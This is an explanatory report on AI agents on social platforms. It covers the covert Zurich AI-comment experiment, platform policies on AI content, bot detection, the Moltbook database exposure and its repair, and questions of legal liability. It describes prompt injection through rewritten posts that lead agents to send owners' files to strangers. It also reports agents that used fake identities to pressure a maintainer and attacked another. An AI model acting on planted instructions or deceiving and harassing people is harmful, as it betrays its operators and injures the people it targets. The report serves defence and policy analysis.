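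In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. Counting the accounts that support a change is therefore a poor way to decide whether a project should accept it.

### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit community r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there between November 2024 and March 2025. Some comments included claims of personal experience that no model could have, such as being a trauma counsellor. The community's rules required members to disclose AI use, and the researchers had not asked the participants for consent.

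Volunteer moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them, and made it public in April 2025. Reddit then banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer said the company had already detected many of them, but enough comments got through for the experiment to continue for months. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

Comment volume would have been a poor way to detect the experiment. Its accounts posted 1,700 comments in about four months, or roughly 14 a day combined, which is few for a busy community. The researchers said they had checked every model-written comment before posting it. If so, the case is weak evidence of what agents do unattended. It does show that a disclosure rule gives moderators no information when an operator chooses to ignore it.

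Moderators can make it harder for agents to pass as people by comparing an account's claims over time. An account that presents itself as a counsellor on Monday and as a patient with a conflicting history on Thursday deserves a closer look. This takes more work than checking posting speed, and it can intrude on real people who change details to protect their privacy. Keeping the comparison private and asking the account holder before acting would reduce that harm.

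### What policies on AI content leave out

A company could try to cover all these cases with a policy on AI-generated content. Gao and colleagues examined the public rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025, before OpenClaw or Moltbook existed. Twenty-seven stated how they governed AI content, and the other 13 had no explicit rules for it. The counts below overlap because one platform can use several approaches.

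| Approach | Platforms out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to AI material | 25 |
| Require, encourage or apply AI labels | 18 |
| Restrict payment for AI content | 6 |
| Set extra limits on posting or sharing it | 5 |

Most of these rules cover what users post. They hold the user accountable and rarely treat the AI system as a participant with its own account. This works for an agent's scam post, which a platform can remove like any other scam. The rules give less guidance on an agent that votes, follows people, sends requests for review or reads thousands of pages, because it can do all of these without producing AI-generated content.

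Labelling rules also fit agents poorly. Six platforms required disclosure mainly for realistic content that might mislead viewers, such as a fake video of a real person. Such rules would often not cover an agent's ordinary text comments. Nine platforms looked for hidden marks that AI services attach to images, audio or video, but a plain text comment has no media file to carry them.

Stricter platforms had other reasons for their rules. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-written answers partly because people could get them from a chatbot themselves. Yelp banned AI-written reviews. Medium allowed AI-written articles but limited the reach of fully generated ones by keeping them out of its recommendations. Gao and colleagues suggest this is a practical response to unreliable text detectors.

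People wrongly identified as AI had few ways to object. Thirteen platforms applied AI labels automatically, but the researchers found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that described a way to appeal a mistaken label.

The study can't show that the 40 platforms had no rules for automated accounts. Its software collected pages by searching for terms such as "AI", "LLM" and "deepfake", but not "bot" or "automation", so it could have missed an older bot policy that never mentioned AI. The study also excluded Wikipedia, GitHub and Discord, which all had rules for automated accounts. A site reviewing its policies should therefore compare its AI rules with its bot rules and check which cover an agent's votes, messages and reading as well as its posts.

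### The No Kings suspension

Sites can make the opposite mistake and shut people out. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition during a day of nationwide protests in the United States, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. The coalition said its page was unavailable for about 90 minutes and its organisers remained locked out for some time after it reappeared.

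Meta called the suspension an error and apologised, but its explanation changed. On Saturday, a spokesman blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. On Sunday, he said a tool associated with Claude had read profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in intense bursts. Organisers had told The Guardian they posted only a handful of times, which fits the second explanation better.

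Nobody has publicly identified the tool's operator or explained how its activity became connected to the coalition's account, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Finally Explains No Kings Suspension as AI Tool Triggers Bot Alarm*. The operator may have been a supporter gathering material for the campaign or somebody unconnected with it. The use of Claude doesn't show that Anthropic had any part in the suspension.

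Sites have reasons to limit automated reading. Wikimedia, the organisation that hosts Wikipedia, reports that bots account for 65% of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which nearby servers hold as copies, while bots also request obscure pages that the main data centres must supply. But a high reading rate by itself justifies slowing the requests, not taking an account offline, as Meta did to a political group. Slower reading would have inconvenienced an honest user for a few minutes. A patient data collector could keep collecting under the limit, so a site would also need to track the total amount read.

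### What behaviour can reveal

Evidence that activity is automated is weak evidence that a model chose the actions without specific human direction, as with posting times on Moltbook. It is also weak evidence of malice.

| Case | Automation | Agency | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Strong evidence from 59 hours of activity | Likely, but private logs are missing | The post was hostile; the operator's intent is disputed |
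| TomWikiAssist | The account disclosed it | Uncertain; the operator may have suggested posts | No clear evidence |
| r/changemyview | Models wrote the comments | Low, since researchers set the task and reviewed the output | Deliberate deception, for research |
| No Kings | Meta detected bursts of rapid reading | Unknown | Not established |

Moderators can use posting volume to find the most active automated accounts, but they will miss many agents. In Goyal and colleagues' two-week comparison, the busiest Moltbook agent wrote 4,219 texts and the busiest Reddit author wrote 216. A limit of 216 texts would have caught that agent without flagging any Reddit author. But the average agent wrote only 14.8 texts, while the busiest 1% of Reddit authors averaged about 32, so a limit low enough to catch the average agent would also have flagged many of Reddit's most active members.

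About 42% of the agents wrote only once, and no posting limit can distinguish them from people who also wrote once. The comparison covers only five communities, so it leaves out anything those accounts wrote elsewhere. Agents built to pass as people would probably be harder to find, because Moltbook's agents had no reason to hide their activity.

An account that stays active through several nights, reads rapidly and sends near-identical messages gives stronger evidence of automation than one that triggers three measures of speed, because a single burst of activity can trigger all three. Even good evidence of automation could come from a screen reader, a scheduling tool or an approved bot, so a site should let people explain the software they use before it removes their account.

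A site can match its response to the evidence. If the evidence shows only that an account is automated, the site can slow the account and ask for its operator to respond. If the account is also posting without a required label, moderators can hold new posts until somebody answers. They should immediately remove a personal attack or a scam, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and suspend any account that is causing serious damage. Moderators don't need to be certain that an account is run by an agent before taking any of these steps.

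A site can run a new detector for several weeks before letting it impose penalties. The trial should cover a protest, an election or another event that makes ordinary people unusually active. Staff can then review a random sample of flagged accounts and contact any established organisations among them. As with post filters, they should also review some accounts that the detector did not flag.

After launch, moderators can record which signal triggered each suspension, how long each mistaken suspension lasted, and when the owner regained full control. The owner may not regain full control until after the page is public again.

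## Responding to a breach and assigning responsibility

Suspending an account makes sense only if its usual operator controls it. In Moltbook's first days nobody could be sure of that, because an intruder could have posted as any agent on the site. Published reports describe in detail how outsiders found the flaw and how the site fixed it, but contain little about what Moltbook did for the agents that read the site before the fix.

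### What was open on Moltbook

The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly and the firm Wiz independently found the fault. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public on 31 January 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media had checked for itself that agents' keys were accessible.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. Sites that use Supabase often put a key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. This is safe as long as the database also has row-level security, a set of rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the public key gave anyone access to the whole database, logged in or not. Wiz's staff found the key within minutes of browsing the site.

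| What was open | Amount | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' access keys | About 1.5 million | Post and send messages as any agent |
| Claim tokens and verification codes | Stored with each agent's record | Try to claim somebody else's agent |
| Email addresses | About 35,000 | Send owners deceptive messages |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them and use any passwords or keys inside |
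| Public posts | All of them | Rewrite them |

Some reports give a much lower number of email addresses, including Financial Express, which puts it at over 6,000. Both figures may be right, because the lower one may count only owners' addresses. Wiz also found 29,631 addresses in a separate list of people who had signed up for a planned developer product, and adding the 6,000 to that list gives about 35,600.

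TechRadar warns operators that if their agents were connected during the four-day exposure, the agents' API keys were public. This applies to the keys the agents used on Moltbook. An operator's key for a model provider would have leaked only if an agent had put it in a message or post, and Wiz found some OpenAI keys in private messages. The four-day figure is also based on the assumption that the database had been open since launch, but Wiz's timeline starts only when the firm contacted Moltbook.

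#### Three hours of repairs

| Time (UTC), 31 January to 1 February | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer by direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the fault |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables that hold agents' keys, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | Moltbook closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that it can still change posts |
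| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks changes to posts |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the 29,631 addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

The repair took 2 hours and 54 minutes from the first report, which is fast for a new site. But Moltbook secured the database one group of tables at a time, and Wiz kept finding gaps. Anyone could still rewrite posts for 75 minutes after the first fix. Shutting off all outside access at 22:06 would have ended the danger sooner, but it would have taken the whole site down.

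Closing the database didn't cancel the keys people might already have copied. TechRadar reports that Moltbook also went offline temporarily and reset every agent's key. Wiz's timeline doesn't include the reset, so it's unclear how long a stolen key would have kept working.

### Why write access is worse than a leak

A leak gives an intruder a copy of what the site stored. With write access, the intruder can also choose what thousands of agents read. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) connects the breach to what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages to the outside world. One malicious post could lead such an agent to send its owner's files to a stranger, and the owner might not notice.

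An intruder who can rewrite posts can reach readers by changing one that is already popular. Most new posts on Moltbook disappeared from view within minutes, but a rewritten popular post keeps its author's name, its votes and its position in the ranked feed. A filter that checks posts only when agents submit them would miss the change, because the intruder edits the database directly.

Wiz proved that this was possible by changing the title and text of a live post. MacCleery (2026), in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, writes that intruders could also inject commands directly into agents' sessions. Wiz demonstrated a less direct route, in which an intruder plants text on the site and an agent has to fetch and obey it. A well-defended agent might refuse, but an intruder could have tried the same text on every agent that opened the feed.

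Wiz doesn't report that anyone misused the access, but its test can't rule that out. The firm says the exposure raises questions about all posts, votes and scores from that period. The same questions apply to early research on Moltbook, since several of the data sets described earlier include 31 January. If somebody changed a post before a researcher collected it, the new text would appear in the data as the original agent's.

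### An order of response

An intruder with both write access and stolen keys can return by either route, so a platform has to close both before it starts cleaning up. The table below follows that order. Its last column lists only what public accounts confirm, and Moltbook may have done more.

| Step | Reason for doing it at this point | What Moltbook is known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop all writing | Until then, an intruder can undo every later step | Blocked changes to posts 2 hours 38 minutes after the report; went offline at some point |
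| 2. Revoke keys | Copied keys still work after the database closes | Reset every agent's key |
| 3. Preserve logs | Cleaning up can destroy the record of what changed | Nothing confirmed |
| 4. Remove altered posts | Agents would read them again after reopening | Deleted Wiz's test post; no wider search confirmed |
| 5. Tell operators what their agents read | Operators can't see this from their side | Nothing confirmed |
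| 6. Have memories checked | Saved instructions outlast deleted posts | Nothing confirmed |
| 7. Reopen in stages | A small group of agents can reveal what the cleaning missed | Nothing confirmed |

#### Closing both routes

The platform should block writing for the whole database, because staff who lock tables one at a time could miss one. It should also stop sending posts to agents so they don't keep reading whatever the intruder left. Moltbook's agents follow a page of instructions from the site at each visit, so staff need to check that page before any agent can fetch it again. Honest agents lose some hours of activity, but this harms their operators far less than a successful attack would.

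Issuing new keys is harder than cancelling old ones. On Moltbook, the claim tokens and verification codes were also exposed, so anyone presenting them could have been an intruder. A safer method is to send a new link to the owner's confirmed email address. An intruder may know the address but would also have to break into the mailbox to use the link. Accounts without a confirmed owner would have to stay closed or start again. That would be hard on honest operators who never claimed their agents, but the platform has no safe way to tell them from an intruder.

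Moltbook's reset couldn't cancel the OpenAI keys that agents had shared in private messages. Only the OpenAI account holders could do that, and a thief could have run up charges in the meantime. A platform should warn these people first, even before working out how the breach happened.

#### Finding what the intruder changed

Staff need to copy the database and its access logs before they delete anything. The copy will contain private messages, so few people should have access to it, and it should have a deletion date.

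Staff can look for altered posts by comparing each post's current text with an older backup and checking for differences that ordinary edits don't explain. But if the database had been open since launch, Moltbook had no backup from before the exposure. Copies that researchers had already collected could help, since two copies of the same post from different hours would show whether its text had changed in between, though not who changed it. Posts that nobody had copied before the change would remain doubtful.

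Staff can hide a suspicious post at once and decide later whether to restore it. When Moltbook blocked write access, Wiz could no longer undo its test edit to a post, and the site's team deleted the post a few hours later. That edit was easy to find because Wiz had reported it, but an intruder might change one sentence in a long guide, which would be harder to find.

#### Telling operators and checking their agents

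After a breach, the platform can use its logs to tell each operator which altered posts their agent fetched, when it fetched them, and what instructions the posts contained. Operators can then search their agents' memory, configuration and skills for that text, and check whether the agents sent messages or ran commands soon afterwards. A general notice of the breach would give operators little help with this search, because an agent can read up to 450 posts in three days of check-ins.

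Preparing such lists takes time, so it makes sense to send two notices. The first can go out within a day and tell operators to disconnect their agents from email and files. The second can follow when the lists are ready. Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies, Article 33 also requires a company to report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A genuine notice shouldn't ask for a password or a key, because the intruder may have the owners' addresses and criminals can use them to send convincing imitations.

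#### Letting agents back in

A platform can first reopen to a random group of agents with confirmed owners and watch for phrases from the altered posts. If one returning agent in a hundred still carried a planted instruction, a first group of 300 would include at least one such agent with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An agent might carry the instruction for days without repeating it, so a first hour with no repeats is weak evidence that the instruction is gone. Staff should also test a sample of old keys. If any still works, or if a post changes without a matching request in the logs, the platform needs to block writes again.

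Two simple preparations would shorten the response to a breach. A platform can publish a security address that someone monitors, which would be more reliable than the direct message on X that Wiz had to use to reach Moltbook. Before launch, the platform can also test a copy of its database by trying to read and change every table from an account with no privileges.

### Moltbook's terms before and after Meta

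If an agent had obeyed an altered post and harmed someone, Moltbook's rules at the time would have been an odd guide to who was responsible. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026) describes five short rules under which agents were responsible for what they posted, while people were expected to monitor and manage them. Shapiro wrote the article with help from ChatGPT, but DigitalToday, relaying a Business Insider report of 16 March 2026, gives the same account of the old rules. An agent owns nothing and can't be sued, so anyone it harmed could get no compensation from it.

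Within days of buying the site, Meta replaced these rules with legal terms that make users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes the terms as covering agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios de las acciones* reports that users are responsible regardless of how closely they supervised the agent, or whether they intended or knew about what it did. Moltbook isn't liable to users it suspends for breaking its policies, and it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of anything agents write.

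One user reported on X that Meta also cancelled every agent's key in March, and that owners had to verify themselves and accept the new terms to get another. If so, this was much like the key reset after the breach, except that returning owners also had to agree to the new terms.

Such a contract assigns responsibility mainly between Moltbook and its users. The matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked, for example, had no agreement with that agent's operator, and a victim in the same position on Moltbook would have to rely on general law. Moltbook's terms also cannot cancel duties that the law places on the platform.

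The clause also works only if somebody can find the user. Most registered agents have no confirmed owner, and an operator who did claim an agent can abandon the email address and X account used to claim it.

X has made a similar change. Under its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 9 October, users are responsible for their use of the service, including features that act autonomously for them. This summary of the terms doesn't call users solely responsible, and it covers X's own features, whereas Moltbook's clause covers software that users bring from elsewhere.

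### Who should answer for the harm

Suppose that, during the Moltbook exposure, an intruder had rewritten a popular post, and an agent that read it had emailed its owner's client list to a stranger. Under Moltbook's current terms, only the operator would be responsible, although four parties besides the intruder would have contributed. The operator connected the agent to email, Moltbook left the database open, the model's developer trained a model that followed the planted text, and the agent software's developers chose a default that put strangers' posts in the same conversation as the owner's private history.

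#### The case for operators

Operators decide what their agents can access, and often only the operators know what that includes. The operator in the matplotlib case, for example, gave the agent its instructions and could have stopped it at any time. Operators also benefit from their agents' work. If they had to pay for the harm their agents cause, they would have a reason to supervise the agents and to withhold email access from those that don't need it.

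Making one person responsible also simplifies claims. If four parties share liability, each can blame the other three, and a victim may need records from all of them to show who contributed what. Under Moltbook's clause, an operator also can't escape responsibility by saying that the agent acted on its own.

#### The case against making operators solely responsible

Agent owners can't prevent every harm. None of the roughly 17,000 on Moltbook could have secured the site's database. Suppose Moltbook could have done so with ten hours of work. If each owner had instead spent an hour isolating an agent from private data, the total would have been 17,000 hours, and intruders could still have rewritten posts. A rule that puts the whole loss on owners gives the platform little legal reason to secure its database. It would still have its reputation to consider, but that wasn't enough to make it do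 so in January.

MacCleery argues that agents' users are often the victims, and that the law gives them almost no protection. For example, she writes that OpenClaw fetches new instructions every four hours and carries them out without telling its user, but that schedule came from Moltbook's instruction file, which operators gave their agents when they joined. The correction supports her argument in one respect, because the platform had shaped what agents did on their owners' machines.

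Holding only the operator liable can also leave a victim without compensation. An operator may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money, while a platform or a large model developer could pay. That is a practical reason to make these companies share liability, though having money doesn't by itself make a company responsible.

#### Matching responsibility to control

A fairer rule would make each party answer for the part it controlled. In the example, Moltbook would answer for leaving the database open, and the operator for giving an agent that reads a public forum access to a client list. The intruder would bear the most responsibility, if anyone could find them. Each case would depend on evidence, though, and a platform that keeps poor logs might benefit from the gaps. A court or legislature could address this by presuming that a post was altered unless the platform can show otherwise.

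Responsibility is harder to assign to model developers. They can train models to resist injected instructions, and they know far more than operators about how often that resistance fails. But the same model serves many purposes, and a developer can't see what tools an operator has attached or what the agent did while running on another company's model. It seems reasonable to hold developers responsible for what they claim and test, such as a stated resistance to injection, but much harder to justify holding them responsible for every use of their models.

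Developers of free agent software control its defaults and warnings. Liability might lead them to choose safer defaults, but it might also lead volunteers to stop publishing. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects, but it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a service built on such software could still be liable. The directive also covers the destruction of personal data, such as an agent deleting family photographs, but not every kind of financial loss.

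### What the law covers in late 2026

Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for exchanges with a person on at least one side. In the table, "between agents" means that no person writes or reads the messages, although each agent has an operator.

| Law | Main effect | Exchanges between agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts must deal with reports of illegal content and explain their decisions | Covered for stored posts; unclear when no operator is known |
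| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems must identify themselves to people, and generated text must carry a machine-readable mark | Outside the first duty, covered by the second |
| California's bot disclosure law | Bots may not deceive people about what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote | Outside, but unclear if the deceived agent acts for a person |
| US platform immunity, Section 230 | Platforms aren't liable as publishers of what others post | Probably covered; unclear when the platform helped shape the post |
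| China's rules on human-like AI services | Providers must protect people who interact emotionally with such services | Outside |

#### The European Union

The Digital Services Act applies to services that store content for their users, and Article 3 defines a user as a person or a legal entity. An agent is neither, so its operator is the user. The Act's definition of illegal content does not depend on who reads it, so a fraudulent post can be illegal even if only agents see it. Whether a planted instruction is illegal content depends on other laws, such as those on fraud and computer misuse.

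Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for users' illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and removes it quickly after finding out. Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor. This suits a forum with millions of posts, but the host's duties then often start with a report, and agents on an agent-only forum may not send any. Article 16 requires hosts to offer a way to report content. People who can read the site but not post should also be able to report.

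Article 17 requires the host to give an affected user reasons for removing a post or suspending an account, but only if it knows how to contact the user electronically. An operator who never confirmed an address may therefore have no right to an explanation. Larger platforms must also hear complaints under Article 20, and can't leave those decisions to automation alone. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are generally exempt from that article, so members of small forums may have no legal route to an appeal.

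Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first duty is to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless that is already obvious. This covers an agent that replies to a person on Discord, but not two agents talking to each other. The second duty is to mark generated text so that software can detect it, and it applies whoever the reader is. Systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the second duty.

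Free software isn't exempt from Article 50, but it may be hard to say who has to comply. The duties fall on the provider, but an OpenClaw agent combines one company's model, volunteers' software and an operator's instructions. A separate duty to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest falls on the people or companies that use the system. It doesn't apply to someone who runs an agent purely as a hobby, or to text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

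#### The United States

California's law, in force since July 2019, covers bots that communicate with "another person" in the state. It applies only when the bot's user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Clearly labeling the bot is enough to comply. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer targeted a person, but it was not trying to sell anything or influence a vote, so the law would probably not have applied.

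If a seller's agent deceives an agent shopping for a buyer, and the buyer then pays, the law's text doesn't settle whether the seller has misled the buyer. A court could treat the buyer's agent as a tool, like an email program, and find that the seller misled the buyer through it. It could also find that no one deceived the buyer about talking to a bot, since the buyer never talked to anyone.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of information that another person or entity provided. That other party could be the agent's operator, and perhaps the model's developer. The statute doesn't require the reader to be human. The protection is weaker if the platform helped create the harmful content. Moltbook gives agents instructions and suggests what to write about, so a claimant might argue that it did more than host their posts. A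 claim about an unsecured database is different because it concerns the platform's own conduct, not what somebody posted. Section 230 also doesn't protect a platform from federal criminal law.

It is doubtful whether model developers can rely on Section 230. A model composes new text, and a developer who is partly responsible for creating that text can't easily describe it as information from someone else.

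#### China

China's rules on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer emotional interaction to the public in China. An exchange between two coding agents does neither. A network such as Chirper is harder to classify. Conversations among its AI characters would be outside the rules, but a feature that let people form a relationship with a character could bring the service under them.

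An agent's legal duties can change within a single check-in. It might answer another agent's post, which creates no duty to identify itself, and then send a direct message to a person, which may create one in the EU. A platform that labels every agent and records which ones can contact people won't have to work out afterwards which messages needed a label.
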